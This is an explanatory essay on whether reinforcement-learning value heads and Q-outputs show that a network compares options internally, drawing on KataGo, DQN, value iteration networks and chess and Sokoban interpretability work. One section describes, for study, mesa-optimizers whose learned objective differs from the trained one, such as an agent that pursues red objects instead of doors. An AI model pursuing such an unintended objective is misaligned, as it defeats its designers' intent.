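# Why state-value heads and Q-value outputs do not show that a neural network has learned to compare options

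## Value functions, network outputs and how an action gets chosen

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many neural networks trained this way output an estimate of how well things are going. The network in a Go program may output the probability that the player to move will win, and a network trained on Atari video games may output one number per joystick action, estimating the points that would follow from it. Programs built around such networks often play very well, but strong play and these outputs are not enough to show that the network compared the available moves. That also depends on what the numbers estimate and how the program gets from them to a move.

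### States, rewards and policies

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's reinforcement learning tutorial, defines most of the standard terms. An agent is the system that learns and acts, and it interacts with an environment step by step. The state, s, is a complete description of the environment at a given step. The agent takes an action, a, and receives a reward, r, which is a single number. An option is any action, move or plan open to the agent at that moment.

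The return is the total reward over a run. Designers often discount it, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

One example is an agent on a grid with no walls. The agent can move one square north, south, east or west. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the run ends when the agent reaches a goal two squares east of its starting square. The return is therefore minus the number of steps taken, and the best possible return from the starting square is −2.

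### State values and action values

A state value, V(s), is one number estimating the total future reward expected from state s. An action value, Q(s,a), is one number estimating the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. Both definitions must also specify how the agent will behave afterwards, because an agent that acts badly from a good state can expect less reward than one that acts well.

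For a fixed policy π, V^π(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π from then on. The optimal versions, V*(s) and Q*(s,a), are defined the same way, but with an optimal policy in place of π.

In the grid, going east twice reaches the goal in two steps, so Q* for east is −2. A first step in any other direction leaves the goal three squares away, making four steps in total, so Q* for north, south and west is −4. Now suppose the agent follows a fixed policy. In the starting square, it goes east half the time and north half the time. Everywhere else, it heads east until it reaches the goal's column, then goes straight to the goal.

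| First step | Q* | Q^π for the half-east, half-north policy |
|---|---|---|
| East | −2 | −2 |
| North | −4 | −4 |
| South | −4 | −4 |
| West | −4 | −5 |

The entry for west differs because the way back runs through the starting square, where this policy may waste steps on a detour to the north. The state value under the policy is the average of its action values, weighted by how often it takes each action: half of −2 plus half of −4, or −3. The optimal state value is the highest of the optimal action values:

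V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a)

Here that gives V* = −2. The equation relates two quantities that the task fixes. It does not show whether a network must compute a maximum to output V*.

A third quantity, the advantage, is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how far an action's value is above or below the state's value. With the optimal values, it is 0 for east and −2 for the other directions. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with one stream for the state value and another for the advantages, and trained it on Atari games. In the driving game Enduro, they measured which parts of the screen each stream's output was most sensitive to. The value stream responded to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream depended little on the picture when the road ahead was clear, but responded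 strongly when a car was immediately in front. This roughly fits the definitions, because upcoming traffic affects how well the race is going even when no collision is close enough for the choice between left and right to matter.

### From the network to a move

A neural network can only approximate these functions, and V(s) and Q(s,a) without a star or a π stand for its estimates. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Most of the computation in a pass usually happens in the trunk, the part of the network that all its outputs share. A head is a small final part that turns the trunk's activity into one kind of output.

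Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the network of the Go program KataGo. A policy head outputs a probability for each move, and a value head outputs the probabilities of a win and a loss for the current player. If a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, the win probability is a state value. The network also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end, what the final score will be, and how the opponent will reply on the next turn. KataGo never uses that last prediction to play. Wu added it because predicting more things improved training. An output can therefore assign numbers to moves without anything using those numbers to choose among them.

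Training adjusts the value head and the trunk beneath it so that the head's output for a position from an earlier game moves closer to that game's result. KataGo produces those games by playing against itself, so the head learns how positions turn out under KataGo's own play, and its target is closer to V^π than to V*. KataGo chooses its moves with a tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations, and the policy head learns to predict how that search divided its trials among the moves.

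A Q-network outputs one action value for each available action. The best-known design is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Wang and colleagues took as their starting point. Training adjusts a Q-network so that its number for the action just taken moves towards the reward received plus the discounted highest action value in the next state:

target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The Q-values on the right come from an older copy of the network, which the training code holds fixed for a while because learning is otherwise unstable. In the grid, suppose the agent has just stepped east. The reward was −1 and the highest action value in the new square should be −1, so the target for east is −2. Training can produce this value without anyone supplying it, because the estimates become accurate near the goal first and then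 in squares farther away.

A further step is needed to turn the network's outputs into an action. With a Q-network, this step is usually argmax, which returns the option with the highest number. If the output is −2 for east and −4 for each of the other three actions, argmax returns east, whereas the maximum is −2. During training, many programs occasionally choose a random action instead, so that the agent also gathers experience of actions that currently look poor.

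A policy head usually works through logits and a softmax. Logits are raw scores, one per action, and the softmax is a fixed formula that turns them into probabilities summing to one:

probability of a = e^(logit of a) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all actions

If the logits in the grid were −2 for east and −4 for each of the others, the softmax would give east a probability of about 71 per cent and every other direction just under 10 per cent. The program can then draw an action at random with these probabilities, or take the most probable one. Logits need not estimate reward, even though they can look like action values. Adding 1,000 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas adding 1,000 to every Q-value would make the predictions of reward far too high.

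A state value alone does not determine which action to take. A network may correctly output −2 for the starting square, but that number does not show that the agent should move east. To get a move from state values, designers put the network inside an outer loop, which is ordinary program code that runs the network several times and combines the results. KataGo's tree search is one such loop.

### Methods for looking inside

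Researchers cannot tell from a network's outputs alone how it produced them. They also have to examine its internal activity, the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity, such as the distance to the goal, from a network's internal activity. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activity contains that information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

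Ablation means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting its activity to zero, and measuring what changes. A large change in the output is evidence that the output depends on that part, but it does not show what the part computes.

Activation patching replaces the activity at one place in the network with activity recorded there on a different input. Suppose the network outputs east on a grid whose goal is to the east. If patching in activity from a grid whose goal is to the north changes the output to north, then the activity at that place has a causal role in setting the direction.

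### Why the difference matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI safety research, particularly *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition is deliberately about internal structure rather than behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a good shape took place in the human who designed it.

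Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues ask when the trained network will also be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They worry that its objective could differ from the one the designers trained for. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that pursued red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

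A value output can look like half of this definition, because it is an explicit number that the network computes and that is high when things are going well. But the definition also requires a search, in which the system generates or represents several candidates and chooses between them by their scores. Q-values look closer to the definition because each one belongs to a candidate action, but networks can compute them in very different ways, as an example in Hubinger and colleagues' paper shows. TreeQN is a Q-network whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its Q-values, so it is an optimizer by design. An ordinary DQN also outputs a Q-value for each action, but nothing in its design includes a search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a sufficiently expressive DQN could learn an algorithm like TreeQN's, but the Q-values alone could not show that it had.

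They also give a reason why training might produce internal search. The work of finding good actions can happen during training, which then leaves behind a set of finely tuned rules of thumb, or it can happen afterwards, each time the network runs. Suppose the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, x the amount the network performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) what it costs training to produce a network capable of that. The optimization applied to each situation is then

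(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Adding one more unit of x is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N units from training, so a more varied environment strengthens the case for search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it shows at most that training can favour learned search. They also argue that when designers supply a search themselves, as in the tree search of a Go program, learning one benefits the network's performance less. If they are right, some of the best-known networks with value heads have been trained under conditions that favour learned search less. For chess without a built-in search, they guessed in 2019 that a plain DQN that played well would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search internally.

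The definition is harder to apply to an actual network than to state. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and called his own paper's definition very mechanistic. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, layers use an operation called attention to draw on different parts of the input. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that attention scans many items and reweights them, so an attention layer might technically count as search. The essay predicts that researchers who look inside trained networks will mostly find messy stacks of heuristics with some search-like elements, similar to how a chess grandmaster plays with one second to move, and no clean procedure that tries each option in turn.

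That prediction may well be right for many networks, but the question still matters. Heuristics can map a position straight to a good move, or they can produce rival candidates whose relative strength determines the choice, and these are different mechanisms even when both are untidy. The attention example is inconclusive because a network can reweight parts of its input without representing any options. A usable test therefore has to specify what counts as representing an option and what it takes for one option's score to count against another's.

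## What counts as a learned comparison among options

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a network has learned to compare options. The closest published definition comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. On these definitions, a network can have a plan without searching for one.

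Their definition doesn't specify whether trained weights or hand-written code must select the option. The five conditions below also settle this. They are a working standard for this argument, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different one.

### Five conditions

A network makes a learned comparison among options if:

1. it represents two or more options during the same computation;
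2. each option has a quantity that tracks how good it is, and these quantities share a common scale;
3. some operation depends on how the quantities relate to one another;
4. the result of that operation governs the choice;
5. trained weights do this, and the design did not force it.

"The same computation" usually means one forward pass. Recurrent networks carry activity over from one pass to the next, so for them it means all the passes that lead up to one action. The options have to be present together because otherwise the network could not compare them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero considers several possible move sequences. But a network could represent several sequences without scoring any of them.

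The quantity attached to an option can be any internal activity that rises when the option gets better and falls when it gets worse, even if it is not an estimate of reward. If a designer put a wall just north of the agent in the grid, the quantity for north should drop. Activity that is high for east only because east was the most common action in training would fail this test. The quantities also need a common scale, because subtracting the number of walls to the north from the distance to the goal in the east gives a number that does not indicate which way to go.

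A network compares options only if its choice depends on how their scores relate. Suppose east has a score of −2 and north a score of −4. One network goes east whenever east's score is above −3, and another goes east whenever east's score minus north's score is above zero, so both go east. If north's score rises to −1, north becomes the better move. The first network still goes east because its rule doesn't include north's score, while the second switches to north because it compares the two scores.

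The result of a comparison also has to govern the choice, because networks can contain information that they do not use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets from the first line. They trained probes on the activity at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens (words or pieces of words) later on average. The probes found information about the coming rhyme in the largest models of all three families tested. Ma and Rui then patched in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the most effective layer switched 63 per cent of the completions to the new rhyme. This estimate is rough because it rests on five pairs of prompts, but the same patch had almost no effect in any other model they tested. Those models relied instead on the rhyming word in the first line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*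 (2025) reports that in chess, learned priors (roughly, the general tendencies a network acquires in training) can override the results of look-ahead. A network could likewise compare moves internally without the result affecting its choice.

The requirement about trained weights is there because the claim being tested is that training produced the comparison. One way to check is to imagine the network with random weights. If the design still compares each option's slot with the others, the designers supplied the comparison and the network did not have to learn it.

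### Evaluation, selection and looking ahead

To evaluate something is to give it a score. Comparing options requires at least two such scores, so a network can evaluate one option, or the current state, without comparing anything.

Selection is a broader idea. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* describes a selection process as one that can produce many candidates and get feedback on each. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer along it. The missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target but steer by a formula, without searching. A controller can also use selection. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back the moves it plays, but it chooses each move by searching.

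Selection does not always involve comparing options. Demski's most basic example is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. A search can work the same way, generating options one at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough. It checks each option's score against a fixed threshold rather than against other options' scores, like the rule that goes east whenever east's score is above −3. A network that has not learned to compare options might therefore still search.

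Finding the best option also doesn't require a comparison. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. The discussion below it contrasts this with Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations that computes the solution directly, without trying any candidates. On the open grid, the rule "if the goal is to the east, go east" likewise gives an optimal move directly, without computing a score for north.

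Looking ahead also differs from comparing options, because a network can work out the consequences of one line of play without considering another. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found strong evidence that Leela's policy network represents future moves and uses them. They list as a limitation that they studied single lines of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which they say one might call search. Some definitions of planning do not require a comparison either. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An agent that forms one plan, notices that a wall blocks it and repairs the plan could meet all three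 requirements without considering a rival plan.

### Four places where a comparison can sit

Even when a system compares options, the comparison may happen outside the network. It can happen in an outer loop, a fixed output layer, the training code or learned weights, and one system may compare options in several of these places.

KataGo's tree search compares options in an outer loop. Leela normally uses tree search too, but Jenner and colleagues left it out and ran the policy network once per position, because they wanted to study what had emerged within the network.

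A fixed output layer compares options after the trained weights have produced their outputs. During training, the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied sampled its actions from a softmax. After training, it always took the action with the highest logit. Switching rules required no change to the weights, so the weights had learned neither rule.

Comparisons in the training code, such as the maximum in a DQN's training target, happen before anyone uses the finished network. Training data can also carry the results of earlier comparisons. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined had learned from tree searches by an earlier model, so comparisons between moves helped to shape its weights even though no search ran in the experiments. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) call ordinary deep networks that map observations to actions reactive, and attribute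 their success to the learning algorithm, which trains them to select actions with good long-term consequences. A network trained in these ways can still map each situation directly to one move.

A comparison among options counts as learned only if the network's learned weights perform it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one candidate, a winner-takes-all mechanism found in a Sokoban network. In this mechanism, stronger path segments suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

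### Hard cases

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target. If the room is at 18 degrees and the target is 20, it turns the heating on. It has two options, on and off, but no score for either. It fails the standard because it compares a measurement with a goal rather than one option with the other.

A lookup table of best moves stores one move for each position. Whoever filled in the table may have compared thousands of moves, but using it only requires retrieving one entry. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. A complete table would play exactly like a perfect search, so good play alone cannot show whether a system compares moves. Tamar and colleagues similarly concede that a reactive policy could in principle learn the optimal policy for each task, given a rich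 enough network and enough training data to cover every task configuration.

A reflex policy that sums features is harder to classify. Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and training has given it this rule for a single output:

output = 2 × food on the left − 3 × danger on the left − 2 × food on the right + 3 × danger on the right

The agent turns left if the output is positive and right if it is negative. The arithmetic is the same as computing a score for left and a score for right and then subtracting. But if the network adds all four food and danger terms in one step, it never computes a score for either option, so it does not count as having learned a comparison. A network with one more layer could compute the two scores first and then subtract one from the other with trained weights, and it would count even though it behaved identically. The difference is slight in a network this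 small, and some people may think it doesn't matter, but in a large network it determines whether there are option scores for a researcher to find and change.

Value iteration networks clearly compare options, but their designers built the comparison in. Value iteration is a classic planning method that repeats two steps for every state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × the expected V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

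Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the expectation is over the states s′ that might follow. In the grid, if V starts at 0 everywhere, the action values at the starting square reach their optimal values within a few rounds. Tamar and colleagues built these steps into a neural network. One layer has a channel for each action, which holds that action's value at every square, and the next layer takes the maximum across the channels. The network repeats this a set number of times. A trained layer then turns the action values at the agent's square into action probabilities.

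Training can determine the rewards and action effects that the module plans with, so it strongly influences the scores. These networks also generalised better than ordinary convolutional ones on unseen maps with random obstacles. But the module would take the maximum across the action channels even with random weights, so it fails the requirement that the design not force the comparison. The trained layer after the module could contain a further comparison, but the module's presence is not evidence of one.

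Attention combines fixed and learned operations more closely. An attention layer uses trained matrices to compute a score for each pair of positions in the input from the activity at those positions. A fixed softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the layer passes information between positions in proportion to those weights. Raising one score lowers the weights on the competing positions, so the weights always depend on how the scores compare.

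*Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes a similarity to search, but this holds only if the positions represent options and the scores track how good those options are. The softmax does not guarantee either condition. With random weights, it would still compare the scores of different positions, but the positions would be words or board squares and their scores would be arbitrary. If training led the positions to represent possible moves, the scores to reflect how good those moves were, and the result to determine the network's move, the network would meet the standard even though the softmax is fixed. All networks are made of fixed operations such as addition and multiplication, and the standard requires only that the design did not force those operations to compare options.

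Leela's network has one position for each square of the chessboard, so attention between squares could easily be mistaken for a comparison between moves. The attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) that stood out most to Jenner and colleagues often carries information from the square where the player's second move will land to the square where the first one lands. Those moves are not alternatives, because both belong to the same line of play.

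### Whether the agent includes the argmax

In practice, the agent that plays the game is a Q-network plus an argmax, and that agent does score its options and take the best one. The whole program therefore compares moves, as does KataGo with its tree search.

The claim, however, is about what training put into the weights, and the argmax provides no evidence about that. It would work the same way on the outputs of a random network or a lookup table of action values. An image classifier that picks the highest of a thousand label scores also chooses among options in this sense, but few people would conclude that its weights had learned to deliberate between labels.

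Where the comparison happens also affects what the designers know. If a fixed argmax compares Q-values, the designers chose what those values are supposed to estimate, and they can read every one. If trained weights make the comparison, training has determined which quantity decides the outcome, and that quantity may have no label. Pointing to an argmax that programmers wrote therefore does not address the worry about mesa-optimizers' objectives.

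Networks train with these fixed operations in place, so their weights adapt to them. If anything, this makes a learned comparison less likely, because a network has less need to select an option internally when an argmax selects one from its outputs.

### Learned and built in as a matter of degree

Another objection is that "learned" and "built in" are the ends of a scale. Bush and colleagues place planning agents on such a scale. AlphaZero and MuZero, which play games, use handcrafted search algorithms, though MuZero learns its model of the game. Other agents use partly learned algorithms, and one, Thinker, uses a search algorithm classed as fully learned. Small design changes can move a network along the scale. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) questioned the strict architectural biases of value iteration networks and replaced their built-in maximum with an update by a general-purpose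 recurrent unit. If such a network still compares actions, the comparison is due much more to training than it would be in a value iteration network.

The objection is right about the scale, and the best response is to ask where each part of a comparison came from:

| Part | Q-network with argmax | Value iteration network | Internal comparison with no planning module |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | Design | Design | Training |
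| Scores | Training | Training, within a fixed formula | Training |
| Operation that compares them | Design | Design | Training |
| Link from the result to the action | Design | Design and training | Mostly training |

A comparison carried out partly by learned weights and partly by program code can be described as partly learned. But an argmax in ordinary program code is not a learned comparison, because the weights contribute nothing to that operation.

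The amount of search is also a matter of degree. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts no sharp point at which networks begin to optimize. The five conditions require only two options, so a network could meet that requirement by comparing two crude candidates once, which is far less search than a tree search over thousands of positions.

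## Why a value for the current state evaluates no alternatives

A value head outputs one number for the current situation. When that number is accurate, it is natural to suppose that the network has considered its options, because a position is usually good only if it offers a good move. The argument against this inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To compare options, a system needs at least two options and a score for each.
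2. V(s) is one score, and it belongs to a situation rather than to an option.
3. Therefore an output of V(s) contains no comparison among options.

The usual design of a value head bears out the second premise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for a value head on a language model:

V(s) = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers that the trunk outputs, w is a list of trained weights and b is a trained constant. The head multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. No action appears in the formula. Some designers put a small network before the output, but the result is still one number for the situation.

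V(s) is a single number whether or not the trunk scores and compares moves while computing it. The value output is therefore not evidence that the network compares options, though it doesn't rule it out.

### What the number leaves out

Many sets of action values fit the same state value. For example, V* is −2 in each of these grid situations. A move into a wall uses a step and leaves the agent where it was.

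| Situation | East | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal two squares east | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Goal two squares north | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Goal one square north and one east | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Goal two squares east, walls on the other three sides | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A network that outputs −2 is always right, but the output doesn't indicate whether to go east or north, or how much a wrong move would lower the return. V* = −2 implies only that at least one action is worth −2 and none is worth more.

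The dueling network built by Wang and colleagues is a working example of this. It adds the same number, the output of its value stream, to the advantage of every action. The value stream therefore can't change which action comes out highest, and a program that only needs to pick an action can ignore it. Wang and colleagues separated value from advantage so that the value stream could learn which states are good without learning what each action does in each state. They tested the idea in a simple corridor environment, where they added actions that did nothing. With 10 or 20 actions, the dueling network learned accurate values faster than an ordinary Q-network.

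### The objection from the best action

There is a serious reply to all this, and it starts from the equation that links the optimal values:

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s,a)

If a network outputs V* accurately, its output equals the value of the best available action. If that action becomes worse, the output must fall, unless another action is just as good. If a better action becomes available, the output must rise. In chess, one hidden sacrifice can turn a lost position into a won one, and an accurate value must reflect it even though dozens of other legal moves lose. An output that tracks the best alternative this closely over thousands of positions depends on the alternatives in the same way a maximum does. It is hard to see how a network could get this value right without finding the best alternative, which sounds like comparing.

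An accurate V* does carry information about the best action, as the objection says, but what a number equals doesn't show how a network computed it. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n equals n(n + 1) ÷ 2. A program that outputs 5,050 for n = 100 may have added the hundred numbers, or it may have multiplied 100 by 101 and halved the result. The equation guarantees that both methods give the same answer, so the answer isn't enough to determine which one the program used. Likewise, V* = max Q* relates two functions, and a function can be computed in many different ways.

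### Two networks with the same output

The open grid shows this with networks small enough to write out. Let dx be how far east the goal is and dy how far north, with negative numbers for west and south.

The distance network computes

V = −(|dx| + |dy|)

which is minus the number of steps to the goal. It needs only four hidden units of the commonest kind, the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The absolute value |dx| is ReLU(dx) + ReLU(−dx), and |dy| works the same way. At the starting square dx is 2 and dy is 0, so the output is −2. The network has computed V* exactly without a score for any move.

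The four-score network scores each move as −1 minus the distance remaining after it. At the starting square, these action values are −2 for east and −4 for the other moves, and the network outputs the maximum, −2. The two networks give the same output on every square except the goal, where the run is already over.

Taking a maximum requires no special component. As Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, sets out, one layer of ReLUs is enough for two numbers:

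max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

With a = −2 for east and b = −4 for west, the ReLU receives a − b = 2 and returns 2. Adding that to b gives −2. With the two scores swapped, the ReLU receives −2 and returns 0, so the result is still −2. The ReLU does the comparing, since it outputs the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if a is not larger. A second layer can then compare the larger of the east and west scores with the larger of the north and south scores.

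A researcher who opened the four-score network might therefore look for a unit that receives two scores with equal and opposite weights and whose output is added back to one of them. But networks can also compute a maximum in other ways. A knockout among six numbers takes three hidden layers, and researchers had wrongly conjectured that no network could find the maximum with fewer. Myrisiotis gives a network for six numbers with two hidden layers, of 17 and 41 units. Each unit in the second layer combines several pairwise maxima, so none simply holds the winner of a match. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the two-layer result to twelve numbers. Training could produce any of these arrangements, or an approximation to one, so failing to find a knockout in the weights would not prove that a network takes no maximum.

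Finding a maximum would not prove much by itself either, because a maximum compares options only if its inputs are scores for those options. Every ReLU is the maximum of its input and zero, and |dx| is the maximum of dx and −dx, so the distance network computes many maxima. They don't compare moves, because dx is an offset on the map rather than the value of going east.

Even the four-score network does not fully meet the standard for a learned comparison. It compares scores for moves but outputs the highest score rather than the corresponding move, so the comparison determines only a prediction. It would help determine a choice if a policy head on the same trunk used the result.

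### Value heads that estimate an average

So far the argument has granted that the value head estimates V*. Most value heads estimate V^π instead, which is a weighted average of action values where V* is a maximum. This average does not have to appear in training any more than a maximum does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard training loss, the squared difference between the head's output and the return that actually followed. Under the half-east, half-north policy on the open grid, half the agent's runs return −2 and half return −4. The output v that minimises the average squared error,

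½(v + 2)² + ½(v + 4)²

is −3. Training reaches it from pairs of a square and a result. Those pairs don't include which actions were available, or even which one the agent took.

If the policy improves until it always goes east, every run returns −2 and the head's output moves to −2, which is V*. The head then outputs the value of the best action, although its training involved no maximum over action values.

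PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this sort of value network, called the critic, alongside the policy. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based world, with a reward of 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Their critic estimates the chance that the current policy will succeed. The correct estimate for a given situation changes as the policy learns, even though the available actions and their immediate effects stay the same. PPO's training code uses the critic's estimates to calculate whether the action the agent took turned out better or worse than expected, and never scores the actions the agent didn't take.

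Chess gives an even clearer example of a value that depends on who is playing. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from online games between people, adding the players' ratings as an input. Its value head estimates the result if people with those ratings play on, so the same board can have different values for a beginner and a master, and neither value has to match the result of perfect play.

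The clearest measurements come from Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which the winning move ranks first in some middle layer but not in the final policy. On average, the value head gave the player a 21.6 per cent chance of winning at the puzzle position and 75.6 per cent after the winning move. If the head's output at the puzzle position had tracked the best available move, the first figure should have been close to the second. The paper also averages the head's values for the positions after every legal move, weighting each by the policy's probability for that move. The result was 23.0 per cent, very near the 21.6 per cent the head gave the puzzle position.

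In one of these puzzles, a rook sacrifice wins the queen. The head gave a 99.5 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1 per cent after any other move. The policy gave the sacrifice a probability of about 32 per cent and a quiet king move a higher one, so the average of the head's values after each move, weighted by the policy, is also about 32 per cent. The head's value for the puzzle position was 20 per cent, which is below that average and much further below the maximum.

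The match is looser on 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, where the head gave 63.0 per cent and the weighted average was 70.4. Even a close match doesn't show that the network computes an average over moves. Inferring that it does would repeat the mistake about V*, with an average in place of the maximum. The figures do show that this value head can be badly wrong about the best available move while being roughly right about how its own policy will fare.

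A value head can also be good at telling strong situations from weak ones but poor at telling one action's result from another's. Researchers check this by running the head on the result of each action in turn, which is itself an outer loop. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, did so with Cosmos Policy, a robot-control model that generates an action, a prediction of the scene afterwards and a value. After further training, its value head scored situations that ended in success above those that ended in failure up to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then took single situations and shifted the robot's planned movement by a few centimetres in different directions. The correlation between the head's ranking of these variants and their actual outcomes averaged 0.01. A linear probe of the model's internal activity for the same predicted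 scenes reached 0.19, so the network contained some relevant information that was lost in the head's output. Gao, Cao and colleagues attribute this to training, because the loss depends mostly on differences between situations and very little on differences between actions in the same situation.

Critics for language models show a similar weakness. In mathematical reasoning, *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value networks barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps. Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained a critic that put 57 per cent of 195 pairs of actions in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, though it did better when its two values were far apart. The objection assumed that the value accurately follows the best alternative, so poor ranking makes the objection much weaker for these networks, although it doesn't prove that a trunk never compares actions.

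### Walls and unfamiliar positions

Defenders of the objection can fairly complain that an open grid is too easy. If a wall blocks the square directly east of the agent and the goal is still two squares east, the shortest route is north, east, east, south. V* is then −4, but the distance formula still gives −2. Researchers know this weakness well. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, compares a baseline distance that ignores obstacles with the true shortest distance on the part of the map the agent has seen.

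If the walls are in new places every time, memory won't help either. A strong chess network likewise has to value positions that never occurred in its training. It has no stored answers for these positions, so valuing enough of them accurately rules out pure memorisation. On this view, the network must be working something out, most naturally the value of its best option.

The network must be working something out, but that could be something other than a lookup table or a maximum over moves, such as a learned distance. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that when each step carries a penalty and the task is to reach a goal, V* is minus the smallest total penalty of any route there. Its network maps the current state and the goal to points in an abstract space and outputs a distance between them. The distance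 can differ in the two directions, as the effort of walking does on a steep hill, but it always obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Training makes the distance the network assigns between states and their goals as large as possible, but the distance between two states that the agent moved between in one step can't exceed the cost of that step. The paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which stop moving apart when the shortest chain is taut. In the same way, the lowest-cost route sets the largest distance the network can assign. The paper proves that, when actions have predictable effects, the ideal version of this procedure recovers V* exactly. The proof holds with or without obstacles, and the method also did well on a set of maze tasks. The training objective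 doesn't score actions or take a maximum over them.

This answers the point about walls but only part of the point about new positions. The method fits one environment at a time, so the layout of a maze ends up in the weights. A network that receives a different maze with each input has to do more than rely on a layout stored in its weights.

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that had learned to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 points. The models represented the parts of each graph in a space that reflected its overall pattern of connections. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a path-finding method that moves greedily through the space. Each greedy step still selects one point over others, but the result suggests that a network can get distances from a learned map without trying out whole routes.

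There is also an exact method that works for any arrangement of walls. It marks the goal as reached, then at each tick marks every open square next to a reached one. The number of ticks until it marks the agent's square is the length of the shortest route, and V* is minus that number. A network with enough layers could do this for mazes it had never seen, and it would track only whether each square has been reached, without estimating what each move is worth.

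Whether that amounts to comparing options is arguable. The agent's square counts as reached as soon as any neighbour has been reached, which looks like checking each neighbour against a fixed condition. But for yes-or-no scores, "any" and "maximum" are the same operation, so it could also be called a comparison of very crude scores. The five conditions don't settle this case cleanly, but it does show that a network can do much more than recall a memorised answer without scoring four moves and picking the best.

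The objection still has some force. As the positions become more varied and the values more accurate, fewer shortcuts could produce those values, and it becomes more plausible that the network computes a maximum internally. This justifies looking for such a computation but doesn't show that it exists, and the justification is weaker when the value head is inaccurate or estimates an average.

### Changing the second-best action

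The equation for V* suggests a test that needs only the network's outputs. V* is a maximum, so it depends only on the highest action value, and making the second-best action worse should not change it.

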